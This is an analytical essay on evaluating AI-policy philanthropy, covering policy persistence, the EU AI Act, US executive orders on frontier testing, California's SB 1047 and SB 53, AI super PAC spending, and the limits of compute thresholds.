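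These studies describe how long policies survive, but a funder also needs to know whether a policy would have been adopted later if it had failed the first time. *Persistence in Policy*, by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, covers more than 800 state policies put to close referendums in the United States since 1900, and compares those that narrowly passed with those that narrowly failed. The result of such a close vote is almost a matter of luck, so the two groups should be alike in other ways. Passing raised a policy's chance of being in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points.

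That is far more persistence than a constant 10% yearly chance of repeal would produce. At that rate, only 12% of the winners would still be in force after 20 years and 1.5% after 40, so the gap between winners and losers could not be 40 points by then. The risk must fall steeply as a law ages. Freitas-Groff's evidence suggests that this is because people stop thinking about the issue after the vote, so whatever they decided stays. This is encouraging for funders in policy areas that get little attention, but less so for those in AI, which gets more political attention every year. An executive order that one person can cancel is also quite different from a law that voters approved.

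Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) finds that the major American reforms that last tend to change the interests and institutions around them. After Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, it abolished the board that had set fares, and airlines rebuilt their businesses around competition, so a return to the old system had few supporters and no agency to run it. The tax reform of 1986 removed many special tax breaks but left lobbyists and legislators free to bring them back, which they did. Order 14110 created little that companies would lose if it were repealed. The AI Safety Institute was better protected, because more than 45 companies, universities and other groups, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon, had supported giving it a basis in law, though the source for this is Americans for Responsible Innovation, which helped lead the coalition.

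### Where the main policies stand in December 2026

| Policy or institution | Legal basis | Power over developers | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules on general-purpose AI models | A law passed by Parliament and the Council | Can test models, restrict them and fine developers | Parliament and the Council, on a Commission proposal |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | The Commerce Department's general powers | None; companies sign agreements | The president or the commerce secretary |
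| UK AI Security Institute | Part of a government department | None; companies cooperate voluntarily | Ministers |
| US order of June 2026 | Executive order | None on paper | The president |

The EU rules are the hardest of these to remove, because no single election could do it. Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, and models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, test a model itself and have it withdrawn from the market. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's attorney general has been able to seek penalties under SB 53 since January, which Founders Pledge overlooks when it calls the AI Office the first regulator with binding authority over the most advanced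 AI.

These powers are only useful if the office can tell when a developer has broken the rules. Founders Pledge believes that the office lacks the capacity to test for manipulation, one of the risks it has to police. In the first half of 2026, Founders Pledge gave $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research, another safety research group, for tests that the office could use. The two grants made up about 60% of its AI funding in that period. A funder has reason to stress a gap that its own grants fill, but these grants do support enforcement, which a count of adopted laws leaves out. The enforcement powers are four months old, so it is too early to tell how firmly the Commission will use them.

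Pressure to soften the EU AI Act has mainly concerned chapters other than the one on general-purpose models. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, by up to 16 months. It left the timetable for general-purpose models unchanged and proposed giving the AI Office more supervisory responsibilities.

The British and American AI safety institutes both have new names and narrower aims. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons, not on bias or free speech. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. The previous January, Americans for Responsible Innovation had made a close prediction that the new name would stress innovation and American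 leadership.

The testing has continued and, in the United States, grown. CAISI stayed within the government's standards agency, NIST, and kept many of the same functions, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. It renegotiated the agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI had signed in August 2024, and in May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes this as a sharp change from the White House's earlier pursuit of innovation without guardrails. A funder who wanted a public body to test advanced models for help with cyberattacks and weapons still has one after a change of government, but much of the research on bias that the funder might also have wanted has not survived.

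### The order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence.

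The order is weaker than an earlier draft, which would have given the government up to 90 days of early access. Trump called off a signing ceremony in May, reportedly after technology executives objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

Almost nobody outside the government and participating companies can check how the order works in practice. Semafor reported that officials finished the voluntary testing framework by the 1 August deadline, but three sources told Axios that only participating companies would see the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown, including which models it covers. Evaluators can't compare a funded proposal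 with the framework unless the government releases it.

It is also unclear how voluntary the framework is. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that it is voluntary "in name only". The US government's treatment of Anthropic's Fable 5 model supports that reading. Ten days after the order, and three days after the model's general release, the government issued a directive restricting it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, connects the directive to national security concerns and a dispute over a way to bypass the model's safeguards. Companies that saw this might be more reluctant to decline a voluntary test. If so, a scorer who relied on the order's wording would grade it too low.

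### Did the repealed order matter?

A supporter of Order 14110 could see the 2026 order as vindication, since a president who had cancelled federal oversight of advanced models brought some of it back about 16 months later. A sceptic could reply that the models had become so capable that any government would have acted, even without the earlier order. Founders Pledge roughly agrees with the sceptic.

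The two explanations predict different texts. If the 2023 order had shaped the 2026 one, some of its parts should reappear, such as the threshold of 10^26 operations, the duty to report training runs or the definition of a covered model, but none does. Order 14110 used a public measure of compute, required reports and covered biological and other risks as well as cyberattacks. Order 14409 uses a secret test of ability, requires nothing of developers and deals only with cyberattacks. The focus on cyberattacks fits the sceptic's explanation, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos had shown that a model could break into computer networks by itself. So does the choice of agencies. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* observes that the order relies on intelligence and cyber-defence agencies and leaves NIST in a supporting role.

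Some influence may have come through CAISI instead. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that CAISI's testing began under Biden and expected the new framework to build on it. Semafor also reported that the framework would probably resemble evaluations already under way. Designing the framework in 60 days must have been easier for a government that had tested models since 2024. Without CAISI, the White House would probably still have acted, but perhaps some months later or with worse tests. The delay might have been short, because the NSA has plenty of technical staff.

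This suggests that the institute deserves modest credit and the order very little. The order's supporters can claim credit for the 448 days it was in force, but not for the 2026 policy just because it deals with the same subject. The return of federal testing also doesn't show that the repeal did no harm. From January 2025 the government had no general right to know who was training the largest models, and nobody can say what the quarterly reports would have revealed.

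### Paying to keep a policy

If policies decay, a funder can sometimes do more by defending an old one than by winning a new one. Founders Pledge took this approach when it gave the Centre for Long-Term Resilience $100,000 to defend Britain's AI safety institutions. The grant was about 9% of what Founders Pledge gave to AI work in the first half of 2026. The centre has already placed stories in *The Times*, the *Financial Times* and the *Guardian* and on BBC Radio. This coverage shows that the centre is active, but not that any minister is less likely to cut those institutions.

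The case for the grant is that defending an institution costs far less than rebuilding it. Imagine that closing the institute would leave Britain without government testing for two years, and that the grant lowers the chance of closure by half a percentage point. The expected gain is

0.005 × 2 years = 0.01 years,

or nearly four days of testing for $100,000. Whether that is good value depends on what the tests prevent. The figure also depends on Founders Pledge's other belief, that capable models force governments to act. If that is true, Britain would rebuild a closed institute fairly quickly, and the grant would save less than two years of testing. If it isn't, the gap could last much longer and the grant would be worth more.

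Success would be hard to detect, because the institute might have carried on anyway and the funder would have no new law or order to cite. A funder judged by policy uptake would therefore have a reason to neglect this work and fund advocacy for the next bill instead.

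## Counting the opposition that a policy campaign provokes: California's SB 1047

A campaign for a new law can give the law's opponents a reason to organise, an effect that appears in no grant budget. Backlash is opposition that would have been weaker or absent without the campaign. Companies resist many rules that would cost them money, so much of the opposition to an AI bill isn't backlash, and an evaluator has to work out how much of it is. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a month later, is a good test case. Within about a year, California had a milder law, opponents of AI regulation had a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) with about $100 million, and Congress had voted on whether to override state AI laws.

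### The bill and its backers

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, which in California means that they helped to develop it and lobbied for it. They were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which researches catastrophic risks from AI; Encode Justice, a youth organisation; and Economic Security California Action, which mostly campaigns on incomes and corporate power. Open Philanthropy had by then given several million dollars to the Center for AI Safety. SB 1047 was therefore a funded idea, although that money went to the Center rather than the Action Fund, and the other two sponsors had their own donors.

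The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. The first figure matches Biden's executive order. The second exempted models that were cheap to train, however much compute they used. Suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour. Reaching the threshold then takes

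10^26 / (1.44 × 10^18) ≈ 69 million hours.

The bill applies if this costs $2 an hour, or about $139 million in total, but not if it costs $1 an hour, or $69 million.

The bill required developers, before training a covered model, to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety plan explaining how they would test for "critical harms", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage. It barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Developers would also have to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, get an outside audit every year. Owners of large computing clusters would have to check who was renting enough computing power to train a covered model. If a violation hurt someone or put the public in imminent danger, the attorney general could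 seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the compute used in training, or up to 30% for a repeat violation.

Wiener's original bill was stricter than the final version. The law-firm summary Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems* describes a "positive safety determination", which would have required developers to conclude that a model had no hazardous capability and was not close to having one. The final text dropped this requirement. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that Wiener also gave oversight to a nine-member Board of Frontier Models inside an existing agency. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists five rounds of amendments between 5 June and 22 August. In August, after Anthropic asked for changes, Wiener removed criminal penalties for false statements and limited the attorney general's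 power to sue before any harm had occurred.

The bill became milder while the opposition to it grew. It first passed the Senate in May by 32 votes to 1, according to California Compute. The final votes in late August were 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. If senators had been reacting only to the text, the softer version should have drawn fewer noes. The summer's campaign against the bill probably explains some of the eight extra noes in the Senate, although legislators also tend to pass an unfinished bill to the other house and decide later.

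### The veto and the second attempt

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to judging models by their size. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and so applied strict standards even to a large system's basic functions. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

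But Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". The same day he announced that experts would help the state develop safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). One of them, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047 that August. The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. The bill's 30 votes in the Senate were enough for that, but its 48 in the Assembly were six short.

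In their June 2025 report, the experts favoured requiring developers to publish safety information and report incidents, and protecting employees who raise concerns. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, adopted key parts of the report (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), and Newsom signed it exactly one year after his veto.

SB 53 still has a compute threshold, the kind of test Newsom had criticised. The experts may have changed his mind about it, but more likely it was never his main objection. The vetoed bill and the signed law differ mostly in the duties they place on developers, so those duties are a better guide to what he disliked than his veto message is.

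New York followed a similar path. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act, co-written by Assemblymember Alex Bores, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, objecting to its "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, bring the act close to SB 53 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). They also replaced a test based on compute costs with one based on revenue, and cut the penalties (National Law Review, *New York's RAISE Act*, 2026). Andrews, writing for IAPP, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry.

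| Provision of SB 1047 | What became of it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10^26 operations | In the California, New York and Illinois laws | Binding in California; the others start on 1 January 2027 |
| Training cost above $100 million | Replaced in California and New York by annual revenue above $500 million, for the heaviest duties | Binding in California; New York starts on 1 January 2027 |
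| Published safety plan | In all three laws | Binding in California only |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois | Binding in California only |
| Protection for whistleblowers | In SB 53 | Binding |
| Plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster | In SB 53 | Planning only |
| Yearly outside audit | In Illinois only | Enacted; starts in 2028 |
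| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk | Dropped | Not law |
| Ability to shut a model down | Dropped | Not law |
| Customer checks by cluster owners | Dropped | Not law |
| Board of Frontier Models | Dropped in California; New York set up an oversight office | Office open |
| Penalties of 10% or 30% of compute costs | Fixed maximums in California and New York | Binding in California only |

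SB 53 restored SB 1047's documentation and reporting duties, but not the duties that could have stopped a release. It also lowered the penalties. For a model that cost $1 billion in compute to train, SB 1047 allowed a first penalty of up to $100 million if the violation caused harm, while SB 53 allows $1 million per violation.

New York opened its registration site in November. Developers who break the law will face fines of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). The state's attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Incident reports will be exempt from the public records law (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026), so outsiders may struggle to tell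 whether the reporting requirement works.

### Companies and open-source developers

CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, thanked Newsom for the veto and said the bill "would have stifled AI innovation". Google, Meta, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had opposed it too. Developers of open models, which anyone can download and alter, also objected, fearing liability for what strangers did with altered copies and a duty to shut down copies they no longer controlled.

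Wiener amended the bill to address some of the critics' objections. The final text limited the shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control. Anyone who spent more than $10 million on retraining a model, and used enough compute, would count as a developer in their own right. Many critics still opposed the bill.

Most of the corporate opposition to SB 1047 would probably have arisen against any binding law. In October 2023, four months before Wiener introduced the bill, Google urged the EU to reject a special tier for the largest models. That December, Ben Horowitz, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, announced that the firm would start backing political candidates and judge them only on their attitude to technology. He was writing about national politics, and about cryptocurrency as well as AI, so he was probably not responding to the outline of ideas that Wiener had published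 in September.

The open-source protest more plausibly counts as backlash. SB 1047 brought academics and small start-ups into a fight over state law that many of them would otherwise have ignored. They objected mainly to its rules on liability and shutdown, and protested much less against SB 53, which had neither. This part of the backlash seems to have been real but short-lived.

### The super PACs

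Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to support light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Horowitz and his co-founder Marc Andreessen gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. A rival network, Public First, formed a few months after Leading the Future to support stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, and Anthropic has given millions to a related nonprofit on condition that none of the money goes to elections, according to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

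AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. More than a quarter of that went to one Democratic primary in New York City, where Bores was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. He lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Its largest expenditure in a competitive race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Democrats won both houses of Congress (Gil, 2026, *AI and Crypto’s Election Spending Spree Backfired Spectacularly*), and in the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. Leading the Future has just over $20 million left.

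The money may have had an effect despite the lost races. Super PACs also spend to frighten people, and a legislator who saw $8 million spent on attack ads against Bores might decide not to write an AI bill, which would leave no record. But the winner shared much of Bores's position, and Bores says the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026)).

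Cryptocurrency offers the best comparison for judging how much of this would have happened without SB 1047. Sledge describes the AI committees as part of a new type modelled on Fairshake, a crypto super PAC that spent heavily in 2024 to punish hostile candidates and reward allies. Andreessen Horowitz was one of Fairshake's main donors. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) puts spending by crypto committees at more than $130 million in 2024 and $170.5 million in 2026. No AI safety campaign provoked the crypto committees, so some of the same donors were capable of setting up a similar operation without SB 1047.

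Crypto is an imperfect control because the industry had its own regulators to fear. Its example shows that an industry under threat will spend money on elections, and in 2024 SB 1047 was probably the most prominent threat to AI companies in the United States. But the timing suggests that later events prompted Leading the Future. It appeared 11 months after the veto, but only about two months after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act and within weeks of the Senate's vote against a ban on state AI laws.

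An evaluator can turn this into a rough figure. If there was an 85% chance of a committee of the same size without SB 1047, then the bill accounts for

(1 − 0.85) × $100 million = $15 million

of the opposition's starting money. The 85% is a guess, but anything much below 70% is hard to square with what the same donors did for crypto.

This figure leaves out an indirect effect. An evaluator who credits SB 1047 with preparing the way for SB 53 and the RAISE Act must also attribute to it a share of the opposition that those bills provoked. The count should therefore include part of the $8.1 million spent against Bores. It should also include Public First's $15 million, at least to the extent that its donors would otherwise have spent the money on something more useful to them.

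Leading the Future's wins and losses are a poor measure of its strength, because super PACs choose which races to enter. Fairshake told an industry newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, counts 74 wins in 74 races where Fairshake's candidate was the favourite, and 10 wins in 18 competitive races.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

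Congress can pre-empt state laws, or override them with a federal one. After the ten-year ban failed in July 2025, Republicans tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December, President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a proposal from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, to override state laws for three years. The FRONTIER Act followed in July 2026. Congress has passed none of these proposals, and SB 53 remains in force.

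SB 1047 probably had little to do with the push for pre-emption. It never became law, so there was nothing to override, and the states were considering hundreds of other AI bills on subjects from deepfakes to hiring. Trump's December order cites a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination as its example of a bad state law. Technology companies had also sought pre-emption before without being prompted by warnings of AI catastrophe. After California passed a consumer privacy law in 2018, they asked Congress for a national law that would replace it.

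SB 53 and the RAISE Act matter more here, because companies now have to comply with several state laws and would rather have one. That could even help safety advocates, because the state laws give them something to trade. The FRONTIER Act offers the industry a single national rulebook in exchange for federal oversight. Democrats control both houses of the new Congress, which makes it less likely that Congress will override state laws without setting safety rules. However, Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any strict bill would have to survive a presidential veto.

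### Did the failed bill help or hurt?

A count of enacted laws includes SB 53 but not SB 1047. This may understate what advocates achieved in 2024 if the failed bill helped SB 53 pass, or overstate it if SB 1047 also created lasting opposition and made AI safety a partisan issue.

There is good evidence for the first reading. The two bills shared an author and, according to the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53, two of their three sponsors. SB 1047's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, said in their press release on the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), that they would keep working on legislation, and two of them did. The veto also left Newsom with a public promise to act and a panel of experts to advise him. SB 53 looked moderate because a stricter bill had already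 failed.

Some version of SB 53 might have passed even without SB 1047. Newsom had ordered state agencies to study AI risks in September 2023, before SB 1047 existed. In May 2024 the leading developers promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, so by 2025 they would have had to change fairly little to comply with a law requiring them. But a state senator still had to write the bill and a governor had to want it, and SB 1047 had given both of them a reason to return to the issue.

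Voting records offer mixed support for the second interpretation. SB 53 was much milder than SB 1047, yet its final Senate vote was 29 to 8 (LegiScan's *CA SB53*), almost the same as for the earlier bill, as we would expect if the 2024 fight had hardened opinions. In the Assembly, however, 59 members voted for SB 53 and only 48 for SB 1047. Both bills won some Republican votes there, including those of Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis for SB 1047 (FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*) and Diane Dixon and Kate Sanchez for SB 53 (FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models*). An election came between the two bills, so part of the change reflects new members.

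Opinion on SB 1047 didn't divide neatly by party even in 2024. Newsom and Nancy Pelosi, both Democrats, opposed it, while Elon Musk supported it. Since then, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, has called mandated transparency "the right starting point" in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Election spending doesn't split clearly by party either. White finds that AI super PACs spent $50.2 million to benefit Democrats and $28.8 million to benefit Republicans, but the totals are almost equal without the roughly $23 million spent on the Bores primary.

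The evidence that SB 1047 helped SB 53 is stronger than the evidence that it made the issue partisan. SB 1047's opponents stayed organised, but most of them had the motive and money to do so anyway. Three kinds of evidence could change this judgement.

Statements dated before Leading the Future's launch would help most. A memo from early 2025 in which one of its donors cited SB 1047 as the reason to start a super PAC would support the backlash reading, whereas a 2023 memo proposing a Fairshake for AI would count strongly against it. Statements made after the launch are weaker evidence because donors may exaggerate the threat they faced and advocates may enjoy being blamed. For the other reading, the most useful witnesses would be legislators who opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53, since they could say whether the first bill changed their minds or they just preferred the second.

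Comparisons with other technology bills would show how much opposition is normal. An evaluator could take state bills on privacy, social media and crypto that imposed similar costs on large companies, and check how often a super PAC or a push for pre-emption followed within two years. If this happened after most of them, the opposition to SB 1047 was not unusual. The evaluator could also check how often industries get what they want, since heavy spending doesn't guarantee it. The crypto industry had spent heavily for years when its main bill, the Clarity Act, fell far short of the 60 Senate votes it needed in 2026 (White 2026, *Issue 110*).

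Polls could test for partisanship if they had asked the same question before February 2024, after the veto and again in 2026. Say the gap between Democrats and Republicans on AI regulation grew from 5 to 15 points in California and from 5 to 12 points elsewhere. The extra growth in California is

(15 − 5) − (12 − 5) = 3 points.

SB 1047 might have caused those 3 points, but so could something else in California politics. If the bill polarised people in other states too, 3 points understates its effect. Perhaps hardly any voters had heard of it, in which case polls would not show a split among politicians and donors.

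### When backlash outweighs the gain

Even a real backlash may be worth accepting. Suppose that without SB 1047 California had a 40% chance of passing a law like SB 53, and that Congress had a 30% chance of overriding it. Suppose SB 1047 raised the first chance to 70% but, through backlash, the second to 40%. The chance of having a law that survives is then

without SB 1047: 0.4 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.28

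with SB 1047: 0.7 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.42.

The campaign's net gain is 14 percentage points. To cancel that gain, the backlash would have to double the chance of an override, from 30% to 60%. These numbers are invented, and if a campaign raised the chance of a law only slightly, a much smaller backlash would cancel its gain.

The calculation also leaves out the other state laws that a broad federal override would remove along with SB 53, such as rules on privacy, discrimination and deepfakes. The privacy group EPIC has fought every attempt at such an override since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). If those other laws are together worth twice as much as SB 53, a ten-point rise in the chance of losing them is an expected loss of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 units, more than the 0.14 that the campaign gained. A funder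 interested only in catastrophic risk could then record a success while groups working on privacy and discrimination bore most of the loss.

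## Judging whether the adopted policy does more good than harm

A law may do more harm than good even if a funder can show that its grant caused the law, that the law has lasted and that the backlash was small. If so, these findings count against the funder, because a harmful law does more damage the longer it stays in force.

How sure should a funder be before it pushes for a policy? Suppose the policy does G units of good if it works as intended and H units of harm if it backfires, and the funder gives the first outcome a probability of q. The expected value is positive only if

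q × G > (1 − q) × H, or q > H / (G + H).

If the good (G) and the harm (H) would be the same size, the probability that the policy does good (q) has to be above 50% for the expected good to exceed the expected harm. If the harm would be three times as large, q has to be above 75%. H is usually harder to estimate than G, because a grantee has much more reason to describe what happens if its idea works than what happens if it doesn't.

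### Funders' own doubts

Luke Muehlhauser raised this problem in 2020, before any government had adopted a compute threshold. Writing for Open Philanthropy, he said it was difficult to know which "intermediate goals" would clearly improve the outcome. These are goals more specific than "reduce the risk of catastrophe" but less specific than a particular bill. He wasn't sure whether faster AI progress in general would be good, because it might ease political conflict through economic growth or leave too little time to make the technology safe. He had found it harder to tell whether work would help or harm in AI governance than in some other areas, such as grants for technical safety research.

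Muehlhauser had 12 policy ideas by April 2023, but he warned that they could turn out to be net-negative even if his basic picture of the risks was right. His view of chip subsidies shows how easily such a judgement can change. In 2022 he weakly favoured American subsidies for chip factories, and in August of that year President Biden signed a large package of them into law. By the following spring Muehlhauser weakly expected the subsidies to do harm, mainly because they might bring powerful AI sooner, though he added that more analysis "could flip me back". A funder who shared his views and had backed the law would have recorded a success in August and regretted it within a year.

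Open Philanthropy also paid for a survey on the question. In October and November 2022, Max Räuker and Michael Aird of the think tank Rethink Priorities wrote to 229 people they thought knowledgeable about AI governance from a longtermist point of view, which gives great weight to the distant future. *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* reports that 107 replied. Räuker and Aird asked how they would feel about funding for each of 53 intermediate goals, how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was, when they expected AI to transform the world, and what overall plan might get humanity through that change.

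Agreement in the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* would be weak evidence for outsiders, because the people invited already had similar concerns. Disagreement would be stronger evidence, since a funder should be less confident in a goal if people who share the funder's fears can't agree that it helps. The ratings of individual goals have had a limited audience, though. Räuker and Aird (posting as MaxRa and MichaelA) left them out of their public forum post and at first shared them on request. They later opened the folder to anyone with the link but kept rules on how readers may share the contents. The answers are also dated. Aird commented that the survey might have "odd omissions" because they ran it before ChatGPT created new opportunities to influence policy.

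Experts agree much more about what AI companies should do. In *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 51 people from AI companies, universities and civil society for their views on 50 safety practices, such as outside audits. A majority supported each practice but one. But someone who wants every company to hire an auditor can still oppose a law requiring audits, for example because they expect it to drive development abroad or lead auditors to approve everything.

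### Compute thresholds as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that regulators should use compute thresholds to choose which models to examine, and then use tests of those models to decide which safeguards to require. A company that trained a model with more than 10^25 operations would notify the regulator and test the model. Regulators could require some precautions from the start if they were free to drop them later.

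Capability tests and risk estimates are better indicators of danger than compute, but compute is known earlier and has two advantages for enforcement. Companies that rent out chips can confirm how much compute a developer used without seeing its code, and a developer who trains with less compute to avoid the rule will usually get a weaker model.

Sara Hooker, the best-known critic of compute thresholds, calls them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and that no lawmakers have justified the number they chose. She worked for Cohere, an AI developer, at the time, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* draws on her essay, so her employer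 had a stake in the matter. However, her evidence is public, and anyone can check it.

One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion parameters that performs worse than Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion. The comparison exaggerates the difference in compute, because Meta trained the smaller model on far more text, about 15 trillion tokens against 3.5 trillion. At six operations per parameter per token, the totals are

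Llama-3 8B: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 7 × 10^23

Falcon 180B: 6 × (180 × 10^9) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 4 × 10^24.

The better model used about 1/5 as much compute as the other, not 1/22. That is still a large gap, and both models are far below any legal threshold.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks what thresholds are for. They have a point, since much of her evidence is against compute as a measure of risk, and they agree that it is a crude one. But a threshold also fails as a filter if the models it should catch start to fall below it, and a good example came within a few months. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which it reported to be about as good as OpenAI's GPT-4o on many tests. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. This is a third of the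 EU's threshold, and less than a tenth of what Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates for GPT-4o.

The EU has a partial remedy, because the Commission can put a model that falls below the threshold in the upper tier if it judges the model as capable as those already there. A state like California can't do this, because its law depends on the threshold alone.

### Too many models above the line

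A growing number of models exceed the thresholds, although efficient models fall below them. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected how many models would exceed them, based on the growth of AI computing and how developers had divided it among models of different sizes.

| | Above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Public models in April 2025 | About 30 | 2 |
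| Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 165 | 81 |
| 90% range of the forecast | 103 to 306 | 45 to 148 |

The EU's actual caseload may differ from these totals, because some of the models will never be sold in Europe and the database behind the projection omits many less prominent ones. Even so, a regulator will have to examine several times as many models or raise the threshold, as Epoch AI also concludes.

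Raising the threshold isn't obviously right either, because the better training methods that bring small companies and harmless models above it also let developers build dangerous models below it. Kumar and Manning consider a threshold that moves with the frontier and covers any model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far. It would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. But developers would need to know how much compute their rivals had used, which is often secret, and a model that was no safer than before could stop being covered just because somebody else trained a bigger one.

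France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Epoch AI estimates that Mistral, the leading French developer, used 1.1 × 10^25 operations for one of its large models and 2.1 × 10^25 for the next, so a threshold of 10^26 would have exempted both. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and one of the most prominent people warning of AI catastrophe, also supported a revision, so commercial interest isn't the whole explanation. Bertuzzi later reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update by April 2026.

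### Compute spent after training

Reasoning models present a newer problem because developers can improve their answers by letting them work on a question for longer or try it many times, and none of that computing counts towards a training threshold. The philosopher Toby Ord warns in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it. Ansari suggests in *Beyond Training* (2026) that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length.

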